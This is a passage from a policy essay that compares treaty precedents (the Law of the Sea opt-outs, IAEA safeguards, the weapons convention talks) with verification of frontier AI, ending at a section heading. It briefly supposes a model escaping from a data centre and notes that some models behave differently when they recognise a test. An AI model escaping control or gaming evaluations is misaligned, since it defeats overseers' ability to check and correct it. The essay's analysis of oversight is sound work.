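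One response is to let each state decide for itself what the exclusion covers, as the American senators wanted, but a state could then exclude almost anything by calling it military. Arbitrators have rejected this approach for at least part of Article 298, in a separate case that Ukraine brought in 2016 about the waters around Crimea. Mondaq's *Ukraine v. Russia UNCLOS Award On Environment And Navigation* reports that in their final award, issued in April 2026, the arbitrators claimed the power to decide whether waters really are a historic bay, whatever a government's declaration says.

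That case had a mixed outcome. The arbitrators had already refused to decide anything that depended on who owns Crimea. They found that the Sea of Azov and the Kerch Strait are internal waters of both states, so Ukraine lost its claims about navigation there. But they held that Russia had breached its environmental duties when it built a bridge, power cables and gas pipelines across the strait. Babel's *The arbitration tribunal has ruled in the Kerch Strait and Two Seas* reports that both governments announced a victory.

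For frontier AI, the boundary would be even harder to find. Suppose a model escapes from a data centre where a company trains commercial systems and also does classified defence work. The host government would call the incident military, while its rival would call it a commercial accident. In the Kerch Strait case, both sides could give the arbitrators a timeline of the vessels' positions, but arbitrators could not reconstruct what a data centre was doing at a particular hour without records that the host would probably keep secret. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which has its own security exemption, largely avoids such cases because it sends no dispute to a court unless both sides agree.

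### Whether the opt-outs were worth it

The best argument for Article 298 is that China, Russia and France accepted binding judgment on everything it leaves open to judgment. None of them accepts the general compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, which is optional and which fewer than half of the UN's members have accepted. The comparison is not exact, because that jurisdiction can cover any question of international law and Article 298 concerns a single treaty. But it suggests that governments which would never volunteer for binding judgment may accept it as a default if they can exclude their most sensitive subjects. The Soviet Union announced its exclusions on the day it signed in 1982, so it evidently regarded them as part of the deal. It would probably have refused without them, given its general hostility to international courts.

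President Reagan declined to sign the convention in 1982 despite its opt-outs. He objected mainly to its rules on deep-sea mining, which would have bound the United States no matter which disputes it excluded from binding judgment.

Rulings against unwilling states also had some effect. Russia paid half of what it owed over the *Arctic Sunrise*, and the Philippines gained a legal position that other governments now cite. But Russia and China gave way only on points that mattered little to them. China kept its artificial island, and Russia released the Ukrainian sailors when doing so suited its diplomacy. Such a ruling would have little force over an AI project that a government considered vital to its military position. It would also come late, since even the quick interim order in the Kerch Strait case took more than five weeks.

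The condition on the boundary exclusion may be more useful to copy than the courts. Australia excluded boundary disputes in March 2002, two months before Timor-Leste became independent with a claim to the oil and gas between them. Timor-Leste could not sue over the boundary, but in 2016 it used the convention to force Australia into conciliation, the only time a state has done so. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, the conciliators held extensive confidential meetings and got the two governments to agree first on steps to build trust. They signed a boundary treaty in March 2018. The case shows that a state can decline binding judgment on a subject and still have a duty to discuss it before outsiders. The 1982 convention imposes that duty for boundary disputes but not for military activities. Australia and Timor-Leste were not military rivals, so the same method might fail between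 Washington and Beijing.

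## Nuclear safeguards, and what inspectors could check in AI

The Law of the Sea Convention has no inspectors, so outsiders usually examine a state's conduct only after another state brings a case against it. Nuclear treaties rely mainly on routine inspection. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, uses checks called safeguards to verify that these parties keep their nuclear material in peaceful use.

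How much a state must show the inspectors depends on whether it is a nuclear-weapon state, how much nuclear material it has, and whether it has accepted an optional protocol.

### What each state owes the inspectors

The NPT's core safeguards rule requires every non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The state declares all its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. IAEA inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements, and leave seals and cameras to record any movement between visits. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

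States with very little nuclear material can reduce their obligations through a small quantities protocol. The original version suspended most of the safeguards agreement, including routine inspections and the duty to send the IAEA a full opening inventory. In 2005 the IAEA's board judged this a weakness and approved a stricter text, but each state had to agree to the change, and twenty years later some still hadn't. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about states that keep the original text. Saudi Arabia, which was building a research reactor, gave up its small quantities protocol only in 2024.

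States can choose whether to accept the Additional Protocol, which dates from 1997. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme, partly in undeclared buildings at a site they visited regularly. Their accounting of declared material had not revealed it. A state that accepts the protocol must also declare things such as uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit undeclared places to resolve questions, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on site.

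Each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a voluntary offer agreement, under which the state offers the IAEA a list of facilities and the agency chooses which to inspect. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and accept inspections only of particular facilities and materials.

The IAEA's 2025 results, reported in Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, show how much the agency's findings depend on these differences.

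| Terms | States | What the IAEA concluded for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 138 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use in 75; only declared material did so in the other 63, where evaluation continues |
| Comprehensive agreement without the protocol | 32 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Original small quantities terms | 11 | No conclusion |
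| Iran | 1 | Assessed separately |
| Voluntary offers | 5 | Material at selected facilities stayed in peaceful use, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows |
| Particular facilities and materials only | 3 | The items covered stayed in peaceful use |

Three other non-nuclear-weapon states had no comprehensive agreement in force, although the treaty requires one. A year earlier there were four, which Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* names as Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan. None has a significant nuclear industry.

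### What states gain from the optional protocol

Roughly three quarters of the states with comprehensive agreements have accepted the Additional Protocol, even though it is optional and brings more inspection. Some had commercial reasons. Australia, for example, sells uranium only to non-nuclear-weapon states that have accepted it. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* shows that acceptance can be slow. Andorra took almost eleven years to bring its protocol into force after signing, while Australia took less than three months in 1997. Algeria signed in February 2018 but still had no protocol in force at the end of 2024, and neither did Brazil, Egypt or Saudi Arabia.

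Joining also doesn't quickly lead to the stronger finding that a state has no undeclared material. At the end of 2022, 134 states had both agreements, and the IAEA could draw that conclusion for 74 (Hiroshima for Peace, *Hiroshima Report 2024*, 2024). Three years later the figures were 138 and 75. Proving that something does not exist takes years of evidence about the whole country, and an AI inspectorate looking for hidden data centres would have the same difficulty.

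### The American national-security exclusion

In 1967, while diplomats were still negotiating the NPT, President Johnson offered to accept inspectors at American civil nuclear plants. The offer answered a complaint from West Germany, Japan and others, who feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not their American competitors. The treaty let the five nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons, and their voluntary offers were never meant to stop them from making more.

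The American agreement, which took effect in 1980, covers nuclear material in all facilities except those associated with activities of "direct national security significance". More than 200 facilities are eligible for inspection, but the IAEA inspects only a few at a time because it has little money to spare for countries that already have nuclear weapons.

The United States also has an Additional Protocol, in force since January 2009, with a similar exclusion. It need not apply the protocol where doing so would give inspectors access to such activities, or to places and information connected with them. It can also use "managed access", which limits what inspectors see during a visit, for instance by covering equipment or keeping them out of certain rooms. The US government alone decides when the exclusion applies. American senators wanted the United States to have the same freedom to define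 military activities under the Law of the Sea Convention.

China's protocol, in force since 2002, is much narrower and mainly requires China to report on its nuclear cooperation with non-nuclear-weapon states. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states and India all have protocols but not comprehensive agreements, which is why the IAEA counted 144 states with protocols in mid-2025 but only 138 that had both.

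These exclusions do little harm to the nuclear system, because everyone knows that the five states have weapons. They would do far more harm in an AI treaty. If the United States and China could each keep inspectors away from any laboratory with a national-security role, the exclusion might cover much of the work that the treaty was meant to make safer.

### What the IAEA lost in Iran

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006, when the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for eased sanctions, and under that deal it applied the protocol again from January 2016. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran stopped applying the protocol on 23 February 2021, under a law its parliament had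 passed two months earlier.

IAEA inspectors could still measure Iran's declared uranium after that day, because the comprehensive agreement still applied. They knew that by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which could supply material for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. They mainly lost knowledge of equipment, because they could no longer track how many centrifuges Iranian workshops were making or where the machines went. The protocol accounts for only part of this loss, since Iran also ended the extra workshop monitoring it had agreed to in 2015. The gap in the records is permanent because inspectors cannot go back and film the workshops. If Iran built a small secret enrichment plant, the agency could not reliably say how many centrifuges were available to fill it.

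The required layer failed later and for a different reason. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the United States joined nine days later, and Iran then suspended cooperation. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones. On 29 January 2026 the agency warned Iran that without access to the damaged facilities and reports on them, it could not conclude that declared material had stayed in peaceful use. According to the IAEA (2026), Iran replied four days later that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable.

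The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, reports that the IAEA stopped all verification under Iran's safeguards agreement after a second war began on 28 February. Sky News Arabia's *وكالة الطاقة الذرية تدعو إيران للتعاون حول مخزونها النووي* reports that in November 2026 the agency still didn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan or whether it held any nuclear material. The IAEA's director general suggested gradual technical steps that might let inspectors return.

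Other states have punished Iran, but they haven't restored the inspections. The 2015 deal let any one participant bring back earlier UN sanctions without risking a Russian or Chinese veto. France, Germany and Britain did so in 2025, and the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) of 20 November treats the old resolutions as back in effect. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026). But the 2015 deal didn't protect the monitoring of the sanctions from a veto. The experts who were to check whether states applied them needed a mandate from the Council, and in a statement of 17 September, carried by Newsroom America, Britain regretted that Russia and China had vetoed it.

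Iran's experience may also discourage other governments from declaring sensitive sites. Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan were all declared facilities when Israel and the United States bombed them. Both countries had their own intelligence and probably didn't need the IAEA to find such large sites. But a government asked to list its AI data centres will still want to know whether an attacker could use the list.

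### What the American and Chinese experts proposed

In September 2026, two participants in a long-running American–Chinese dialogue published proposals on military AI. They were Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The article describes no inspection body, although its headline suggests inspectors.

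The proposals concern how the American and Chinese armed forces would use AI. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents them as an American and a Chinese perspective on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

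Rules of this kind are closer to Cold War incident agreements than to safeguards. They would be very hard to inspect, because whether a human approved a cyberattack depends on software settings and orders inside a military headquarters. The hotline has a simpler weakness, which is that either side can refuse to answer. The Straits Times cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who points out that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023.

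Some analysts think it is too early even to discuss arms control. A separate Brookings article argues against treating the official AI dialogue between the US and China as a negotiation over mutual limits, and doubts that its next phase can produce agreed red lines. The two governments agreed in late September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The channel lets each government tell the other what happened, but gives neither a way to check the other's account.

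### What states could declare about AI

An AI treaty with inspections would have to rely on facts that a state can declare and outsiders can check. Five subjects come up most often.

| Subject | What a state could declare | What outsiders could check | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Number, type and location of advanced AI chips | Serial numbers, electricity use, satellite images | Chips that were never registered |
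| Large training runs | Dates, chips used, total computation | Computer logs, repeats of short parts of the run | Runs split between sites or labelled as other work |
| Security measures | Controls against theft or escape of a model | Audits and simulated break-ins | Disloyal staff and new methods of attack |
| Safety tests | Tests performed and their results | The same tests, run again on the same model | Secret models, and models that hide what they can do |
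| Incidents | What happened, when, and how the operator responded | Logs, victims' records, staff accounts | Incidents that nobody outside noticed |

The chips are the easiest part to check, because they are physical objects and a handful of companies make nearly all of the most advanced ones. Training, which creates a model by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers called weights, can occupy thousands of chips for months. Incidents are the hardest to check. In the invented treaty article, the operator of the escaped system might be the only one who knew that the 72-hour notice period had begun.

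### Chip registries

A registry would give each chip an identity at the factory and record every sale and move. Inspectors would visit a random sample and check that each chip was where the registry placed it. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips has gone missing and inspectors check *n* at random, their chance of finding at least one missing chip is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 1 per cent missing, 300 checks give a 95 per cent chance. For a given missing share, the total number of chips hardly affects this chance, so the same 300 checks would be enough for a stock of a million.

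A loss of 1 per cent from a stock of a million chips is 10,000 chips. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. An Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in real training. Ten thousand of them would reach the threshold in about 290 days, and a thousand would need nearly eight years. To rule out a secret run of that size, inspectors would need to detect losses well below 1 per cent. Detecting a loss of 0.1 per cent with the same confidence would take about 3,000 checks, which a large agency could afford. Newer chips are several times faster, so a secret run would need fewer of them and inspectors would have to make more checks.

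Chips could also report their location. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built optional location software, so parts of this method are nearly ready to use.

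A registry can detect diversion only of the chips it lists, so it would miss any that a state made secretly or bought before the registry began, and states have already bought millions. Smuggling is another problem. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced they had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. A full registry would also expose how much computing power each country has and where, including any that its armed forces use.

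Trust may be a bigger obstacle than technology. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied there were any. China is unlikely to accept tracking by an American company, and the United States would want more than Huawei's word about Chinese chips. Both governments would need to examine the design and have some way to check each other's factories.

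### Visits to data centres

Inspectors at a data centre could count chips, read electricity meters and compare the cabling with the declared design. They would need permission and training, but no new technology. Satellite images can help them choose which sites to inspect, since the largest AI data centres need as much electricity as a city. But a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need only about 14 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres use, so satellite images alone wouldn't identify it.

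Inspectors learn much less from the visit about what the chips are doing. Racks that train a new model can also answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. Cabling is one clue, because training a large model has usually required fast links between thousands of chips, while answering questions needs fast links only within small groups. A treaty could limit the links between groups at sites that states declare for ordinary service. But this clue is becoming less reliable, because researchers have developed ways to train models over slower connections, and some newer training methods consist largely of having a model attempt problems many times, which small groups of chips can do separately.

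Even a brief visit could expose a company's suppliers, its network design and the weak points in its physical security. Managed access would reduce this risk, as it does at nuclear plants, if operators covered equipment irrelevant to the inspection. Companies could also plan for inspectors from the start. Xinhua reports that the IAEA now works with industry and regulators to design nuclear technology with safeguards in mind. Adding a meter room and a separate route for inspectors is cheap while a data centre is still being designed.

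### Tamper-evident monitoring

To learn what the chips compute, inspectors would need devices that record their work and reveal any interference. Yonadav Shavit set out a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. From time to time, each chip stores a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the training run, including the data and the intermediate versions of the model.
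3. An inspector picks some chips at random, reads their stored fingerprints and asks the developer to show which training run produced them.
4. The inspector repeats a short part of that run and checks that the result matches the record.

The method could detect a secret run or a false claim about how much computation a model took. Repeating part of a run is difficult because chips round numbers slightly differently, so the results may not match exactly. It also requires access to the weights and training data, which a company most wants to protect. The inspector could do the work on sealed computers, in a building that both governments guard, and release only a yes or no answer. Each government would then have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with those computers.

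Other designs put the monitor next to the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by James Petrie and colleagues, proposes combining a processor that checks how the chip is used with an enclosure that reveals or resists physical tampering. The verifier could also attach sensors to the network cables and leave the chips unchanged, which would suit older hardware.

None of this is ready for use between hostile states. Nvidia's recent chips can produce a signed statement of which software they are running, and companies use this to protect data in the cloud. But in October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected server processors, allowing an attacker to fake such statements. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a government has if it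 hosts the data centre.

Mauricio Baker and colleagues reach a similar judgement in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They describe six largely independent approaches: one built into chips, two that use separate monitoring devices and three that rely on people. They think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI by combining these approaches, so that a failure in one would not ruin the whole system. But they warn that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies. The case for redundancy is convincing, though until those technologies are ready, a treaty would depend mostly on people.

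### Outside evaluators and interviews with staff

Evaluators test what a model can do, for example whether it can find flaws in computer systems or help someone make a pathogen. This method is the closest to routine use. In late 2024 the British and American governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, with the companies' agreement.

Inspectors can test only the model that the developer gives them. A digital fingerprint can confirm that the developer later released the same model, but it can't reveal whether the developer kept a more capable one for itself. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a good result may not predict how they behave in use. If a model can help design a weapon, a thorough test report may itself be dangerous, and neither Washington nor Beijing would willingly give it to the other. It would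 be more realistic for each government's own testers to run an agreed set of tests and share the method and whether the model passed. Each government would then be relying on the other's honesty, though they could perhaps build confidence by running a few joint tests on less sensitive models.

Interviews could reveal things that machines can't, such as a secret project or an order to falsify a log. A frontier AI project involves hundreds of people, and a government that wants to cheat must keep all of them quiet. Inspectors can ask several employees the same question separately and compare the answers. But inspectors would also learn trade secrets and could put the employees in danger.

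Interviews depend heavily on whether people feel free to talk, as inspectors found in Iraq. In November 2002 the Security Council gave them the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private, or abroad with their families. At first, most of the scientists they approached refused to speak without an Iraqi official or a tape recorder present. Since January 2026, California has protected employees who report serious AI dangers, but this does not cover disclosing classified military work to a foreign inspector. An engineer in China who spoke candidly to a foreign inspector could be prosecuted under the country's state-secrets laws. Governments could start interviews sooner than chip monitoring, but an employee's silence would prove very little.

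### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear accounting works because removing material from a site reduces the amount left there. If a plant's records list 100 kilograms of plutonium and inspectors measure 92, they know to look for the missing 8. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so inspectors could find every declared copy and still not know whether others exist. A copy of a trillion-parameter model's weights, at one byte per parameter, takes up about one terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

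The IAEA also has fixed quantities to look for. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and tries to detect the loss of that much within a month if the plutonium is in a form ready for weapons use. This figure is fairly stable because it depends on physics. A computation threshold for AI training would become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. A treaty would need a simple procedure for lowering the threshold, and states with large stocks of chips might resist it.

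Weapons-grade uranium has few civilian uses, so finding it where nobody declared it is strong evidence of a violation. Advanced chips have many lawful uses, and the same data centre may serve hospitals and train a frontier model at different times of day. Inspectors would need to show what the chips had computed, which is what they are currently least able to do.

Nuclear safeguards are also a poor political match for AI. Comprehensive safeguards apply to states that have given up nuclear weapons, but the United States and China already have the most capable AI systems. That puts them in the position of the five nuclear-weapon states, where inspection has always been voluntary. The arms agreements between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent. The last of them, New START, allowed each side to inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic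 in 2020 and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The treaty showed that rivals can admit each other's inspectors to military bases, but China was never a party, and the inspectors counted missiles and warheads, which are much easier to count than training runs.

The ease of copying also changes what inspectors should check first. A state can return a missing container of uranium if inspectors find it, but nobody can reliably recall a model once thieves have copied it or it has escaped onto outside computers. An AI inspectorate would therefore need to prioritize security audits and pre-release tests over the accounting that dominates nuclear work. The IAEA's methods are less useful for those audits and tests than for accounting.

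## The conventional weapons convention and the talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in Geneva in 1980, puts nearly all of its rules into protocols, whereas the optional nuclear protocol adds inspections to a treaty that already binds a state. A state joins the CCW's short common text and then picks among protocols on landmines, incendiary weapons and other arms. The United States, Russia and China are parties. Since 2014 the members have also discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human approval and increasingly use AI to do so.

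### A short core and five protocols

The common text governs matters such as which conflicts the rules cover, how states join and leave, and how the parties can add protocols, but it bans no weapon. Under Article 4, a state must accept at least two protocols when it joins and can accept more at any time. There were three protocols in 1980. The parties added one on blinding lasers in 1995, rewrote the one on mines in 1996 and added another on unexploded munitions in 2003.

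The convention has 128 parties. The counts for the protocols below are approximate and date from the mid-2020s.

| Protocol | Main rule | Parties | Military powers in the convention that stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (1980) | Bans weapons that injure mainly by fragments X-rays can't detect | About 120 | None |
| II, as amended in 1996 | Restricts landmines and booby traps | Over 100 | None |
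| III (1980) | Restricts incendiary weapons near civilians | About 115 | Israel, South Korea, Turkey |
| IV (1995) | Bans lasers designed to blind | About 110 | South Korea |
| V (2003) | Requires states to clear unexploded munitions after a war | Just under 100 | Israel, Turkey, United Kingdom |

Iran, North Korea and Egypt are outside the convention altogether.

The two-protocol minimum is easy to meet. Protocol I is a single sentence about a weapon that hardly any army has wanted, so a state can meet half the minimum without giving up anything useful. The United States joined in 1995 with only the first two protocols and accepted the other three in January 2009. Even then it reserved the right to use incendiary weapons against military targets among civilians if it judged that they would cause less harm than the alternatives. France also began with two, in 1988, and accepted the protocol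 on incendiary weapons in 2002. The low minimum may have helped to bring in both countries, which later accepted more protocols, though the United States took fourteen years to do so.

Under Article 7 of the convention, if one side in a war has not accepted a protocol, the states that have accepted it remain bound towards each other but generally not towards that side. This makes it less risky for a state to accept a protocol that a hostile neighbour has declined.

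Parties can see which options other states have chosen, but they have few ways to check whether those states comply. Parties to the amended mines protocol report every year and must punish people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians by breaking it. The convention has no inspectors or court. In April 2022 President Zelensky accused retreating Russian troops of mining homes and corpses. Russia had accepted the protocol, which forbids booby-trapping bodies, but Ukraine could do little under the convention except complain at meetings.

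### When consensus worked

The parties adopt new protocols by consensus, so a proposal fails if any one of them objects. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) cites the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as a success. States gave up little by agreeing to that ban. No army depended on such lasers, although a Chinese company was marketing a portable one. The American defence department had renounced blinding lasers a few weeks earlier. The protocol is also narrow, since it lets armies use lasers for aiming and measuring distance even if these sometimes damage eyesight.

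Landmines were harder to restrict because many armies used them. The 1996 amendment banned anti-personnel mines that detectors can't find and required mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to self-destruct. It left most other anti-personnel mines legal. States could also delay complying with some technical requirements for up to nine years by making a declaration, as China and Russia did.

### Treaties without the main users

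Canada responded by inviting governments that wanted a complete ban to negotiate one separately. The final conference, held in Oslo in September 1997, could settle disputed points by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, failed to get it and did not sign. In December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines and allows no reservations.

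After the CCW's members failed in 2006 to agree on negotiations about cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, Norway led a similar process on them. That process produced a 2008 treaty that now has about 110 parties. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither treaty.

The powers that had stayed out of the 2008 treaty then tried to write a weaker rule. At the CCW's 2011 review conference, the United States, Russia, China and others backed a protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed newer ones under conditions. About 50 states, many of them parties to the 2008 treaty, thought it would make the newer weapons respectable. They used the consensus rule to block it, as the military powers had earlier done to them. This left the main users of cluster munitions under no specific rule.

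The separate treaties still achieved a lot. Parties to the Ottawa treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and parties to the cluster-munition treaty have destroyed all the stocks they declared, nearly 1.5 million munitions. Recorded casualties from mines and leftover explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. The treaties also influenced some states that did not join. WGCU notes that the United States gradually stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stocks without ratifying the ban.

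However, much of this progress depended on peace. Casualties had risen again to more than 5,700 by 2023. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and approved sending anti-personnel mines in 2024. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the Ottawa treaty. They no longer thought it was safe to be bound by the treaty regardless of what Russia did.

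On balance, the states were right to leave the consensus forum, because a country that gives up landmines protects its own farmers and children even if China keeps its stocks. A similar treaty on frontier AI would bring its members much less of that kind of benefit, because so few countries build the most capable systems.

### From discussion to a draft on autonomous weapons

The CCW's members set up a group of government experts on autonomous weapons in 2016. In 2023, fourteen delegations, including Argentina, the Philippines and Nigeria, submitted a full draft of a sixth protocol (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). The members instead asked the experts to prepare possible elements of a future agreement.

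The experts first had to describe what they were regulating. Their working draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes it as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. This wording was provisional, because nothing counted as agreed until everything was. States also argued over whether to limit the draft to "lethal" systems, which could leave other systems unregulated. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recounts that in this debate Austria warned that adopting a poor definition for the sake of consensus could do lasting damage, while the United States thought the group could have both quality and consensus.

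Support for negotiations grew quickly in 2026. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that during one week in March the number of states ready to negotiate from the draft rose from over 40 to over 70, after a group of African states joined. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the convention among these states, about half of the convention's parties.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) called it "significantly watered down". According to the news agency RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. In August, the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, had welcomed the draft report as a record of where states agreed, but said a binding agreement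 would need several more elements. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't predict, and those that target people.

### Who wanted negotiations

Before the review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on new rules and wanted to finish a binding treaty within a year. The United States suggested spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough, as the Russian outlet The Insider reports.

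In October, 163 states voted for a call to negotiate in a committee of the United Nations General Assembly. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* lists the five that voted against it as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine that abstained. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia had opposed a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024, according to Human Rights Watch (2025), but that resolution only arranged further meetings in New York.

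Support for negotiations did not always mean support for binding rules, and accounts of several governments' positions conflict:

- WGCU lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a report in the Guardian, puts both with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey in favour of a non-binding agreement. France may have fitted neither description, because Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* describes it as seeking support for a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions.
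- Antena 3 also counts China among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. China had abstained only weeks earlier, and The Straits Times quotes a French researcher who called its position "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

The French idea is close to a treaty with a core and options, but the optional part would not be legally binding, even on the states that accepted it.

### The week in Geneva

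The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day because it objected to the role of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. Russia demanded that observers speak only at the end of each session, and no other state backed it, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Russia had used this tactic before, and a similar objection forced the convention's 2024 annual meeting to proceed informally, as Varella (2024) describes in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. The parties finished the 2025 meeting in 31 minutes by skipping the general debate.

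Exame's *Conferência da ONU sobre 'robôs assassinos' chega à reta final sem consenso* (2026) reports that by the last scheduled day only one delegation still actively opposed opening negotiations, according to a diplomat who spoke to the news agency AFP. The diplomat did not name it, but participants described Russia as the main obstacle. Other governments may have been content to let Russia take the blame. In a consensus forum, a state that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet as long as another is willing to block it, so outsiders can learn little from the number of open objectors about how many states would accept the proposal.

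The parties reached a compromise before dawn on Saturday 21 November. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", the conference's Swiss president said in remarks carried by Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The dispute over procedure also prevented the parties from formally reviewing the convention and its existing protocols, which was the conference's regular business.

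### What the new mandate commits states to

The parties had already used the word "elaborate" in the experts' 2021 mandate, which United Nations (2022) reproduces. United Nations (2025) gives the 2023 wording, and Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes the latest version.

| Year adopted | The experts' task | Legal force of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | Not settled, though existing protocols could serve as an example |
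| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" | "without prejudging its nature" |
| 2026 | Develop an instrument during 2027 and 2028 on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, alongside other possible measures | Experts to recommend a legal form in 2028, possibly a binding protocol |

The task of the talks has become more definite, moving from measures to elements and then to an instrument, but states have made no progress in five years on whether the outcome will be legally binding. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse" (*Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, Business Standard). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a significant achievement because a binding agreement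 was still possible.

Her description is accurate but generous. The supporters got a deadline much closer to their one year than to the American five years, and a task that goes beyond collecting ideas. But the experts must again work by consensus, as Antena 3 reports, so Russia or the United States can refuse a binding form in 2028 as they did in 2026. Antena 3 adds that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. This is true apart from the 2003 protocol, which mainly concerns clearing up after a war.

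### Whether an optional protocol could help

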